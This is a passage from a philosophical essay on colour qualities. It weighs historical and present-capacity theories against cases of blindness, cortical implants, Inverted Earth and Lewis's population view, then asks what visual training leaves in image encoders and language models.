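The historical theorist could instead say that cDa29's extra states acquired their function during her life. Peters doubts that learning can do this for basic perceptual states. People learn that the red, round thing in front of them is a tomato, but they don't seem to learn to see it as red and round. But Jordan and colleagues think that the cortex of a woman with four types of cone might learn to separate their signals by tracking which ones tend to occur together, though they also cite a modelling study which found that natural scenes may not contain enough information for this.

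Even if this learning does work, it may be the wrong kind to confer a function, because it does not depend on having good effects. A process that strengthens connections because they are active together would do so whether or not the result ever helped cDa29 choose a ripe fruit. She may well have benefited from her extra discriminations, but only after she had acquired them.

The monkeys had more obvious feedback, since they got juice for every correct touch. But they had already learned to touch coloured patches, and the rewards had not helped them with the two difficult colours before the treatment. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would leave the monkeys untested until the pigment had built up and then look at their first few trials. If the monkeys did well immediately, rewards for using the new colours in the test could not explain their success.

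Olo comes closest to that experiment. Fong and colleagues describe no training in which the subjects practised telling olo from other colours and received feedback. The subjects may have learned something about olo while they looked at it and adjusted the dials. But accurate and deliberately misplaced laser doses alternated unpredictably, and the colour changed with the laser's aim. Slow learning could not have switched on and off from trial to trial. Lifelong experience with ordinary colours may have shaped the system that produced olo, but learning to use olo itself cannot have given it its quality. On a historical theory that requires each quality to have its own record of past success, the subjects had no new quality at all, even though they could see that no undiluted spectral light matched olo.

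## Qualities after a perceptual role is lost or reversed

The abilities to see olo and cDa29's extra colours have no history of their own. Conversely, a state can lose a role it once had in telling colours apart, as happens when people go blind. The historical view allows a blind person's visual states to keep their old qualities. The present-capacity view seems to rule this out, but much depends on the cause of the blindness.

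### Four reasons for not telling red from green

If a woman cannot tell a red light from a green one only because her eyes are closed, she still has the ability but is not using it, like Swampman before he opens his eyes. On the present-capacity view, her mental qualities are therefore unchanged.

A person may have a cataract, a clouding of the lens, so dense that no colour gets through to the retina. On the present-capacity view, whether she can still tell red from green, and so still has the colour qualities, depends on where the stimulus begins. If the stimulus is the light at the front of the eye, she has lost the qualities until a surgeon replaces the lens. If it is the light at the retina, she has them all along. The second answer is more sensible, because removing a cloudy lens doesn't seem to give anyone new qualities. But it counts the lens, like a pair of glasses, as outside the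 perceiver, so the boundary between perceiver and stimulus no longer follows the surface of the body.

If she has lost her eyes or her optic nerves but has a healthy visual cortex, her ability is cut off from its receptors, so no pattern of light affects her. Applied strictly, the present-capacity view implies that none of her states has a colour quality any more. The historical view implies that they can keep their colour qualities, much as a damaged pineal gland keeps the function of secreting melatonin.

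An injury to the cortex can make everything look grey to a patient whose cones still work. If the injury has destroyed the patient's ability to tell colours apart, the present-capacity view implies that she has no colour qualities. Rosenthal would first want a forced-choice test, in case the patient can still tell colours apart without being aware of it. The historical view agrees in the simplest case, where no state remains that could have the quality. It could disagree if the injury spared some of the tissue but left it useless for telling colours apart.

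Surgeons also distinguish between a visual cortex that has been cut off from its input and one that has been destroyed. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, an implant in the visual cortex might help with most kinds of acquired blindness, except blindness caused by damage to the cortex itself.

### Flashes without eyes

In 1929 the German neurosurgeon Otfrid Foerster reported that electrically stimulating the exposed back of a patient's brain made the patient see points of light, called phosphenes (*Development of visual Neuroprostheses*). *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* describes two later cases in blind people. In 1968 Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin implanted electrodes over the right side of a blind woman's visual cortex, and she saw light in the left half of her visual field. Edward Schmidt and colleagues later produced sensations of colour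 in another blind patient.

The most relevant patient here is a 42-year-old woman who had been totally blind for 22 years because of glaucoma. Schmidt and colleagues (1996), in *Feasibility of a visual prosthesis for the blind based on intracortical microstimulation of the visual cortex*, placed 38 fine electrodes in her visual cortex for four months. She usually described phosphenes as coloured when the current was only just strong enough to produce them. With stronger currents, they tended to become white, greyish or yellowish.

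More recent trials have concentrated on position and shape. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, describe several of them:

- A patient who had been blind for 8 years received an implant designed for epilepsy. Over 19 months, each contact kept producing a phosphene in much the same place and of much the same size.
- A 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years received 96 electrodes for six months. Of these, 88 produced phosphenes, and electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart produced separate ones. After training she could recognise letters such as I, L and O.
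- In a six-year study of an implant called Orion, six blind participants showed signs of better functional vision, including identifying objects and detecting motion.

Not everyone sees coloured phosphenes. *Virtual Reality for Neurorehabilitation and Cognitive Enhancement* describes phosphenes as colourless flashes on a black background, and Zhou and colleagues list colour among the things that current devices struggle to provide. But one patient's coloured spots are enough to raise the problem. Even if she called one of them blue, on the strict present-capacity view nothing in her could have had a bluish quality, because she had not been able to tell a blue light from any other light for 22 years.

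A defender could deny that it did. Her use of "blue" relied on memories more than two decades old, and she couldn't compare the spot with a blue light. But she didn't have to remember exact shades to notice that some spots were coloured and others white, and it would be odd to accept her reports of where the spots were but reject her reports of how they looked.

It would be better to count the electrical pulses as stimuli. She could tell some of them apart, so an experimenter could build a small quality space from her answers. But a quality in this space corresponds to a weak current at a certain electrode, and nothing about a weak current explains why the spot should look blue.

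The defender could also appeal to what she could do if someone reconnected her eyes. This treats her blindness like the cling film around the sugar cube. However, a surgeon could connect the fibres from the eye in many ways. On one wiring, blue light would trigger the state that the electrode triggers, and on another, yellow light would. She might make equally many discriminations either way, so the rule about best performance doesn't determine which wiring to use. The obvious choice is the wiring she used to have, but that is an appeal to her past.

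Rosenthal unintentionally makes a similar appeal when he explains appearances by how things seem "when one perceives" a certain type of stimulus, though he adds that one needn't be perceiving it at the time. The phrase can refer to what a sighted person perceives today, but for Schmidt's patient it could only refer to perception 22 years earlier.

These reports therefore count against a strict present-capacity view, but they give little support to the historical view. Her cortex had survived, so anyone who thinks experience depends on the brain's present state would have expected it to keep producing experiences of colour. If a duplicate of her had formed by chance in a swamp, the same pulses would presumably have led the duplicate to say the same things.

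### The old flash with a new job

An implant can also give the old states a new perceptual role. Usually, a computer turns a camera's pictures into patterns of pulses. One patient whose flashes were colourless could walk across a room, take a ski hat off a wall and put it on a mannequin's head. Zhou and colleagues mention a patient without eyes who could locate objects with such an implant. In that patient, the states again help to distinguish bright places from dark ones, using input from a camera instead of eyes.

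In another trial they describe, of a device called ICVP, a participant who could otherwise perceive only light used phosphenes to work out which chairs were occupied. The researchers connected the implant to either an ordinary camera or a thermal one. With the thermal camera, a flash indicated something warm, such as a seated person. The same pulse at the same electrode would presumably produce a flash that looked the same with either camera, but if current role alone fixed quality, the flash's quality should have changed with the camera.

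A case from Spain makes it harder to tell whose brain no longer receives signals from their receptors. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo et al., 2026) describes a 65-year-old man who could not perceive light after the blood supply to both optic nerves failed. Three years and ten months later, surgeons implanted 100 electrodes in his visual cortex. Two days after the operation, while researchers were testing individual electrodes, he said he could see people moving. When one researcher moved their arms, he described the arms' position correctly every time. He later read large characters with the device switched off, and he kept some of the recovered sight after surgeons removed the implant.

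A single case can't show for certain that the stimulation caused the recovery. But the patient was seeing with his own eyes, so some connection between them and his brain must have survived. Before the operation, his left pupil had reacted very slightly to light. His ability to see may have been blocked rather than cut off, although he would have failed any test of it. A present-capacity theorist has to say whether he lost his visual qualities and regained them or had them throughout, and testing what he could discriminate before he recovered would not have settled this.

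### People who lost their sight early

All this concerns brains that developed with sight. In people who become blind very early, the visual cortex may come to serve touch or hearing instead, and stimulating it can then have quite different results.

In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia in blind subjects* (2006), Ron Kupers and colleagues trained participants, including people blind from early life, to use a device that turns camera images into patterns of tingling on the tongue. After the training, they applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex from outside the skull. Some of the blind participants felt a pulse as a touch on the tongue, while sighted people who had trained blindfolded reported only phosphenes (flashes of light).

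This result counts against the species version of the historical view. Evolution shaped that part of the brain for vision in both blind and sighted people, so if ancestral function fixed the quality, the blind participants should have seen flashes too. A defender could reply that evolution gave the cortex the broader function of serving whichever sense reaches it during childhood. But, as with cDa29's fourth cone, a broader function does less to determine which quality a person has.

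The individual version predicts their reports better, because these people had learned to use their visual cortex for touch. The present-capacity view also does better, because they were still using it that way. Schmidt's patient favours the individual version over the present-capacity view, because she saw colours even though she could no longer use her cortex for vision, as she had once learned to do. For blindness, an individual's own development therefore predicts the reports better than either her ancestry or her current discriminations. It may do so only because development shaped her present brain, which could itself fix the qualities she experiences.

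### Inverted Earth

In a blind person the old role is missing. Ned Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, described a perceiver whose states take on the opposite role. His planet is like Earth except in two ways. Everything has the complementary colour, so the sky is yellow. And the inhabitants use colour words the other way round, so they call their yellow sky "blue". The story goes like this:

1. Scientists knock out a woman on Earth, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and change the colour of her skin, so that her own body won't surprise her.
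2. They take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces a counterpart who has been living the corresponding life.
3. She wakes up and notices nothing. The lenses cancel out the inverted colours, so the yellow sky puts her in the state that a blue sky used to.
4. At first she is wrong about the sky. She says that it is blue, and by "blue" she still means blue.
5. After many years among people who call yellow things "blue", she means yellow by the word, and her belief about the sky is true.

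Block thinks that what her visual states represent will change along with her beliefs, because yellow things now normally cause them. But the sky will look to her as it always has. So the quality stays the same while what it represents changes, and the two cannot be the same thing. Macpherson (2005), in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, points out that the story also threatens a weaker claim, that experiences which represent the same thing must have the same quality. After many years, her experiences of the sky would represent yellow, as her experiences of bananas did on Earth, but the two would differ in quality.

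In *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, Bartlett traces the planet to a 1982 paper by Gilbert Harman rather than to Block. Harman used it to support the opposite conclusion to Block's. He thought that the sky of Inverted Earth would look orange to someone who had fully adapted to the lenses, even though her brain was in the same state as the brain of someone looking at a blue sky on Earth. For Harman, how things look depends on what a state does in its normal surroundings, and her normal surroundings had changed.

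Dretske took a third position, on which the content of her visual states depends on what evolution selected them to indicate, and a journey doesn't change that. When she looks up, her visual state still represents blue and has the same quality as before. Her beliefs do change, because they depend on learning, so she comes to have a true belief about the sky while her visual state misrepresents it for the rest of her life.

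| | Quality when she looks at the sky, after many years | What her visual state represents |
|---|---|---|
| **Block** | The same as on Earth | Yellow |
| **Harman** | Different | Yellow |
| **Dretske** | The same as on Earth | Blue |

The species version of the historical view leads to Dretske's conclusion. The individual version could lead to Harman's, since decades of dealing successfully with yellow things might give her states new functions. When the change would happen depends on how quickly learning can replace an established function.

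### Tye's two replies

Tye, who also identifies an experience's quality with what it represents, at first explored Harman's position. On this view, the qualities of the woman's experiences would change as they came to represent her new surroundings. She wouldn't notice, because her memories would change with them, so that she would come to remember the skies of her childhood as yellow.

This reply is consistent, but there are good objections to it. If the change is gradual, there must be a period when her state represents neither blue nor yellow, or both equally. It is hard to think of a quality her experience could have during that period, and the quality can't pass through the hues in between, because the sky is never green or red. Tye abandoned the reply for this reason. Macpherson adds the case of a frequent flyer who travels back and forth, putting in her lenses for each visit to Inverted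 Earth, and who spends each journey picturing the sky she has just left. If her memories have to change with her surroundings, her mental image must at some point switch from blue to yellow while she is attending to it, without her noticing.

Bartlett thinks the reply fails even without these difficulties. The claim about memory explains why she wouldn't notice a change of quality if there were one, but it gives no reason to believe there is one. Most people think the sky would go on looking the same, so those who deny this need to give an argument.

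In his 2000 book, Tye changed his position and agreed with Dretske that neither the quality nor the content changes. He relied on a definition on which a state represents a condition if, in optimal circumstances, the perceiver would be in that state when and only when the condition held, and because it held. Circumstances are not optimal when the perceiver has inverting lenses in her eyes. Without the lenses, blue things would cause the state she is in when she looks at the yellow sky, so that state still represents blue.

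This definition does not seem to depend on the woman's evolutionary history, which would have let Tye say the same about Swampman. That mattered because in 1995 he had combined an evolutionary theory for ordinary creatures with a different one for Swampman, based on Swampman's present surroundings. Block had replied that Swampman could go to Inverted Earth too. But Speaks (2009), in *Inverted earth*, asks about a Swampman who forms on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in his eyes. Nobody inserted them, and he has never existed without them. Saying that his circumstances would be better without them requires a standard from elsewhere, such as ordinary human beings.

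Macpherson raises an objection that applies to both Dretske's view and Tye's later view. After forty years, the traveller says that the sky looks blue to her. By then she means yellow by "blue", so she believes that the sky looks yellow to her. But on both views it still looks blue. She would then be wrong about every colour experience she has, even while she is having it. Speaks suggests that this may not follow, because the philosophers who argued that surroundings affect what people mean showed only that this sometimes happens. The meaning of her colour words might depend on her experience instead, in which case she would go on meaning blue by "blue", however long she stayed.

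### Putting the lenses in at home

According to present-capacity theorists, a mental quality depends on which lights a person can tell apart. An experimenter can bring the same lamps to Earth or to Inverted Earth, so only the lenses, and not the planet, could make a difference to the quality.

Suppose the lenses count as part of her. Yellow light arriving at her eyes now produces the state that blue light used to produce, so that state now lets her pick out yellow. As with the crossed channel, if the stimulus determines the state's quality, the quality changed as soon as she got the lenses, so the problem of a gradual change doesn't arise.

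But if she puts the lenses in at home, wide awake, the blue sky will produce the state that yellow things used to produce, and she will surely say that it has turned yellow. If a state's current role fixes its quality, that state should now have the quality that goes with blue, because it has become the one that picks out blue, and the sky should have the same quality for her as before.

It is therefore better to count the lenses as instruments and the light that reaches the eye through them as the stimulus. The present-capacity view then agrees with Dretske and Block that the quality stays the same. But this won't help if the surgeon leaves the patient's eyes alone and crosses connections deeper in the visual system. The patient would still say that the sky had turned yellow, and no lens would explain the change.

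Rosenthal could distinguish how the sky appears to her from the quality of her visual state. He has some evidence that the two can differ. When a picture changed during a rapid eye movement, some people who missed the change reported still seeing an item that was gone, yet he takes their visual states to reflect the new picture. But those were brief lapses on some trials. After the operation, every colour would have to appear to her as its opposite for as long as she remembered the old colours. Qualities that differed so thoroughly from what she noticed would no longer explain how anything looks to her, which is part of what Rosenthal wants qualities to do.

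### Why Rosenthal rules out an undetectable inversion

The traveller can compare her present experiences with her past ones. John Locke had earlier imagined two people whose colour sensations differ from birth, so that a violet gives one the sensation that a marigold gives the other. Both learn to call violets blue, and Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference.

Other people could probably detect a colour inversion in a human being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the most saturated yellows are lighter than the most saturated blues, so a person with the two reversed would rank them differently by lightness. There are also more distinguishable hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. If an inversion mapped the larger set of hues onto the smaller, the person would confuse some colours that others can tell apart.

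The space of the five lights is uneven too, and two of the ten answers would reveal a reversal. The first perceiver can tell C from D but not B from C. A second perceiver whose responses were reversed end to end could tell B from C but not C from D.

Philosophers who want an undetectable case of inversion therefore look for a more symmetrical quality space. Sydney Shoemaker suggested black-and-white vision, and Block suggested creatures whose colour experience resembles ours but lacks the irregularities that would reveal an inversion. Rosenthal replies that symmetry wouldn't help. If a space had two matching halves, every quality on one side would have exactly the same relations as its counterpart on the other, so the space would represent the two as one quality and there would be nothing to invert.

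That can't be quite right. If we consider only A, B and C, where A and C each match B, the space is symmetrical, and swapping A and C would leave the table unchanged. But the perceiver can tell A from C, so by Rosenthal's first premise she must have two different qualities. Those qualities are alike in all their relations but still distinct, like the two ends of a plain stick.

Rosenthal's own definition gives him a better argument. If the quality that goes with A is whatever property enables a perceiver to pick out A, then whichever inner state does this has that quality. Swapping the states for A and C would therefore swap their qualities too, and A would produce the same quality as before. There would be no inversion to detect. Anyone who agrees with Locke will reject the definition, but Rosenthal claims only that an undetectable inversion is impossible if perceptual role fixes quality.

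The perceptual role has to be the current one. If past perceptual role fixed mental quality, two people with a symmetrical colour space could perform identically on every test and still have opposite qualities, because their visual systems had developed under opposite conditions. Rosenthal claims that the relations in a quality space would reveal any inversion, which is further evidence that by perceptual role he means what a perceiver can do now.

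### The usual role in a population

David Lewis proposed a way to identify mental states that doesn't depend on an individual's history or current abilities. His *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) describes a madman and a Martian, both of whom Lewis wanted to say are in pain. The madman's pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to be rid of it. The Martian dislikes and avoids pain as people do, but has a hydraulic system instead of neurons.

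Lewis proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that usually plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in the state that injuries usually cause in human beings and that usually makes them want it to stop. The Martian is in the state that plays this role in Martians. Lewis gave several considerations for choosing the population: perhaps it should be us; it should include the creature, and preferably be one in which the creature is not exceptional; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species.

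Lewis was discussing pain, but the idea carries over to colour. On this reading, a state is bluish if it is the one that members of the population usually use to pick out blue things. This fits the case of Schmidt's patient very well. The pulse put her cortex into a state that blue things usually cause in sighted people, so the spot was bluish, regardless of her abilities at the time. The reading also implies, without appeal to her past, that a surgeon would have to reconnect her eyes the way most people's are connected.

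The theory does less well with the blind people who felt a touch on the tongue. In most people, activity in that part of the brain goes with vision, so the theory seems to imply that they saw a flash. One could reply that their brains were in a different state, or that the appropriate population is people who became blind early. But Lewis's considerations for choosing a population conflict here. These people are exceptional among human beings, which counts against choosing all humans, but people who became blind early are not a species, which counts against choosing only them.

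The larger difficulty is that changes to other people's eyes can change the quality of a person's experience. Suppose surgeons gave colour-inverting lenses to everyone on Earth except one man. Once the lenses had been normal for long enough, the state he is in when he looks at the sky would be the one people usually use to pick out yellow, so it would have the quality that goes with yellow, even though his eyes, his brain and the sky had not changed. Counting earlier generations as part of the population would delay this, but only by making the quality depend on history again.

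Swampman has no species, and if a population must include the creature, he has no population to supply a usual role. Lewis's first consideration avoids this problem. If the population can be us, Swampman has the same qualities as Davidson because he is in the same inner states as an ordinary human being.

A creature that resembles nobody is a harder case. Suppose one forms by chance from some unfamiliar material and gives the same answers about the five lights as the first perceiver. It is never in any state that human beings are in, so we can't use human beings to determine the usual role of its states. The only population left is the creature itself, so the usual role of its states is whatever role they play in it, which is very close to the present-capacity view. If two of its channels then became crossed, there would be no other creature to compare it with to determine which of its responses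 were the usual ones.

Lewis considered a being like this in the case of pain, one that was mad, alien and unique. He admitted that his theory could not count it as being in pain and concluded that such a being was impossible after all. He added that his opinion about the case had never been firm enough to carry much weight.

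## What sensory training leaves in a frozen or text-only network

Nobody can change a person's past while leaving her brain as it is, but engineers can come much closer to this with an artificial neural network. They can copy its weights, freeze them, remove the part that takes in images, or start again from random weights, and then run the same test on every version. Some combinations that are rare or imaginary among people therefore exist in networks, such as long visual training with no remaining way to receive an image.

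### Training on images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, described CLIP, a pair of networks that learn together. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. The researchers collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained the encoders to give each picture an embedding close to that of its own caption. For a batch of N pairs, each round of training goes like this:

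1. The encoders produce embeddings for all N pictures and all N captions.
2. The computer compares every picture with every caption by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. For each picture, it converts the N scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The lower the probability of the true caption, the larger the penalty. It does the same for each caption and the N pictures.
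4. It changes the weights of both encoders slightly to reduce the total penalty.

In symbols, let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity of picture i and caption j, divided by a small number τ. The penalty, or loss, is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first term measures how well the model picks the right caption for picture i, and the second measures how well it picks the right picture for caption i. Dividing by τ magnifies the differences between scores. Suppose a batch contains only a tomato and a lime, and the tomato picture scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the lime's. With τ at 0.07, its starting value in CLIP, the right caption gets a probability of about 95 per cent. CLIP's actual batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each picture had 32,767 wrong captions.

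The text encoder never receives a picture, but the loss depends on the pictures' embeddings, so the pictures help shape its weights. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports a possible trace of this influence. It tests whether embeddings support analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Every text model had the right answer among its top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45 per cent of the time. CLIP's text encoders did worst among the text models and its image encoders did best among the vision models, probably because training had pulled each towards the other.

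CLIP matches pictures with captions but cannot hold a conversation about them. Engineers build systems that can by joining a vision encoder to a language model, a network that learns to predict text. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) lists the usual parts as a vision encoder, an adapter and a language backbone. The adapter converts the encoder's output into lists of numbers like those the language model uses for words, so a picture enters the model much as text would. Further training on pictures and text then adjusts the adapter, and often the language model too.

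### Telling colours apart with fixed weights

A frozen encoder still gives different pictures different embeddings. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) examined about 50 trained, frozen encoders. They sampled 500 colours around each of 18 reference colours. People can tell half of each sample from its reference. Every encoder's embeddings changed faster in some directions of colour space than in others, and the pattern varied with hue. Human colour discrimination is uneven in the same general way.

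The embeddings matched human colour discrimination poorly in detail. For each reference colour, the researchers took the 250 patches with the closest embeddings and measured their overlap with the 250 that people cannot distinguish from it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best encoder scored about 0.22. This is puzzling, because choosing 250 of the 500 patches at random would give about 0.33. The exact scores therefore deserve less weight than the finding that the embeddings vary with colour in an orderly way.

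The method also doesn't give the encoder a JND of its own. A person's answers vary near her limit, but a frozen encoder normally produces the same embedding every time it receives the same patch, so in principle any difference between two embeddings, however small, could separate two patches. To find a threshold, an experimenter needs a system that responds. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* uses the whole system and counts a change as noticeable only if it affects the system's response. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) likewise questions whole models about test patterns, as if they were human observers. Some models gave very different results when the researchers reworded the question, so a quality space built from a model's answers might depend partly on the wording.

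A model's internal arrangement of colours seems to be connected to its answers. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which three models picked the colour most similar to a given one. The researchers extracted a direction for each hue from the models' embeddings. Similarity between these directions correlated with the models' confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for similarity in a standard colour space.

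Frozen image encoders arrange colours differently depending on how they were trained. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven of them with a model of human colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 participants. Encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures came closest, with a correlation of 0.67, while the best of the others reached 0.58. In photographs, encoders trained with captions carried more information about the colour of the main object than about that of the background, while those trained to fill in pictures carried nearly equal amounts about both. An earlier comparison by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, which Igali and Shamoi cite, found CLIP closest to people, but it used people's judgements of colour similarity rather than their colour naming.

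### Five cases

Sensory training in the past and sensory input in the present can combine in five ways that matter here:

1. A frozen network still receives images, like the encoders that Ehab and colleagues tested.
2. A network has an image encoder attached but is receiving only text, as when someone types a question to a chatbot that could also have accepted a photograph.
3. Engineers have removed the image encoder, but the remaining weights still bear the effects of training on images. CLIP's text encoder, used without its partner, is an example.
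4. A network has trained on text alone.
5. A network has the same weights as one trained on images, or the same selectivity for certain images, without any sensory training.

The second network resembles a person with her eyes closed, and the third resembles a blind person whose visual cortex has survived. The fifth corresponds to Swampman. A network's weights are a finite list of numbers, so a random number generator could in principle produce the same list as years of training on images.

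### Comparing two colour spaces

Researchers cannot ask an encoder how similar two colours look, so they measure the cosine similarity of the colours' embeddings. They can do the same with colour words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that training on text brings the embeddings of words that occur in similar contexts closer together. Researchers can also ask a language model for a rating. Each method gives one score for every pair of colours, which they can compare with people's ratings.

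Here are some invented scores for three colour words, where 1 means most similar:

| Pair | People | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red and orange** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **red and blue** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **orange and blue** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The usual method is to correlate the columns. Network 1's scores are bunched closer together than people's, but correlation ignores that difference, so its correlation with people is almost exactly 1. Network 2's correlation is 0.87, which also looks impressive.

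Using correlation assumes that the network's red corresponds to people's red. A stricter method removes the names from the network's colours and looks for the pairing that best fits the scores. Three colours allow six pairings. For each one, the researcher subtracts the network's scores from people's, squares the differences and adds them up. For Network 1, the correct pairing gives the lowest total, 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.26, and the runner-up, which swaps red and orange, gives 0.30. For Network 2, the correct pairing gives 0.30 and the swap gives 0.26, so the method pairs people's red with the network's orange and gets only blue right.

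Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used a more flexible version of this method that lets one colour correspond partly to several others. It can handle many more colours than anyone could pair by hand.

### Colour judgements from text

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave three of OpenAI's early GPT models 14 colours as hex codes, six-character codes that specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should mix. Each prompt included three similarity ratings from people as examples and asked the model to rate another pair. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. The best results for pitch and loudness were about as good, but those for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre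 (0.42) were weaker.

A hex code contains information about the light, so a model might do well by simple arithmetic on the digits. Kawakita and colleagues tested this with 93 colours and similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision. GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.77, compared with 0.71 for a standard colour-difference formula. But when the researchers removed the labels, the matching method paired 91.4 per cent of GPT-4's colours correctly and only 4.3 per cent of the formula's. Guessing would get about 1 per cent right. GPT-4's ratings therefore captured something about human colour similarity that the formula missed. For GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, the method paired 11.8 per cent correctly. When GPT-4 received patches of colour instead of codes, the match was slightly worse.

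These models are now several generations old. Direct training on images still doesn't guarantee human-like associations between words and colours. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 CLIP-style models on 100 words. In every model family, many errors were well above the level expected from disagreement among people.

Kawakita and colleagues also had ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness. The method correctly paired only 7.5 per cent of their colours with those of the typical group. On this measure, GPT-4, working from text, was far closer to people with typical colour vision than colour-blind people were. Yet colour-blind people can distinguish many lights, whereas a network that receives only text cannot tell any lights apart.

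A language model can correctly state that red is more similar to pink than to blue. Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) argue in *Engineering Sentience* that if this expresses knowledge, it is knowledge of the stimuli and of how others perceive them, not of how the system itself represents them. They add that people blind from birth might have the same sort of abstract knowledge.

Suppose an experimenter tries the five lights on a text-only network. If she shines C and then D at the computer, nothing happens, because the network has no input for light. If she types in the first perceiver's table, the network can repeat all ten answers, but the discriminations are still the perceiver's. If she types in the wavelengths, the network can tell D from E, which the perceiver could not do, but only by telling different strings of characters apart. With a hex code, as with the instrument that displays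 wavelengths as numbers, the colours have already been separated before the code reaches the network. So even a perfect match between a network's colour space and a person's would not show that the network can discriminate any coloured stimuli.

### What training on images adds

Training on images might still improve a network's sensory judgements. Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit for colour. GPT-4's correlation with human judgements was 0.15 higher than the older models' average for colour, but it was also 0.16 higher for both pitch and taste, which images should do little to improve.

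Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a more specific effect. They asked two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two models also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini, to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. The non-sensory scales covered emotion or how easy a thing is to imagine. The sensory and movement scales measured how much people experience it through a particular sense or by moving a part of the body. The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

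GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on scales that are more closely related to vision in people's ratings. This relation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the advantage, and about 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. But the paired models differ in more than their exposure to images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of that exposure.

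In a better-controlled comparison, *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) tested text-only models against closely matched counterparts with additional training on images and text. The models answered written questions about which things belong to which categories. The image-trained models often did better, but further tests showed no significant difference in what the models knew about the categories. Visual training seemed to help them use this knowledge to answer questions. The study tested only knowledge of categories, so it leaves open whether images change what a model encodes about colour.

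A network can also become more human-like on sensory scales without any new images. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of how they experience various things through the senses and movement. Although the model can accept images, its ratings for vision before this training correlated with people's at −0.08. After the training, the match between its overall arrangement of English words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Even training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58. The sensory experience that contributed to this improvement was that of the people who supplied the ratings.

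In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) built a model close to case 3, a network that has lost its encoder but kept the effects of images. A language model's word embeddings normally start as random numbers. For words that label parts of photographs, Bylinina instead passed those parts through a frozen image encoder and used the average output for each word as its starting embedding. The model then trained on about 10 million words of text and no images. The image encoders had been trained without captions, so language had not shaped their output.

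The starting values still had a measurable effect at the end of training. Bylinina tested the models on 7,416 items, in which a model should, for example, assign a higher probability to "A cucumber is green" than to "A dune is green". Over three runs, models with a visual start scored 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points higher than models with a random one, and the gain was largest for colour. It is less clear that the gain came from the particular words with visual embeddings, because these also tend to be the most common words. After an adjustment for frequency, pairs of nouns with and without visual embeddings gained about equally. Images had a lasting effect on the network, but the effect appeared in how it processed sentences about green things, and the network could not receive visual input.

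### Asking a text-only model to see

A prompt can also change how closely a text-only network resembles a sensory one. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave 1,024 Wikipedia captions to frozen Qwen3 models, trained only on text, and the corresponding pictures to DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. For each item, they calculated the share of its nearest neighbours that were the same in both networks. If three of an item's ten neighbours matched, it would score 0.3.

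When the prompt asked the largest model to imagine seeing what the caption described, and the model wrote a short continuation, its embeddings became more like those of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images, and less like those of BEATs, an encoder trained on sounds. A prompt to imagine hearing had the opposite effects. One caption was about nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without a sensory prompt, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's neighbours in the embedding space included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the prompt to imagine seeing, the model described rice, omelette and shrimp, and the neighbours were other foods.

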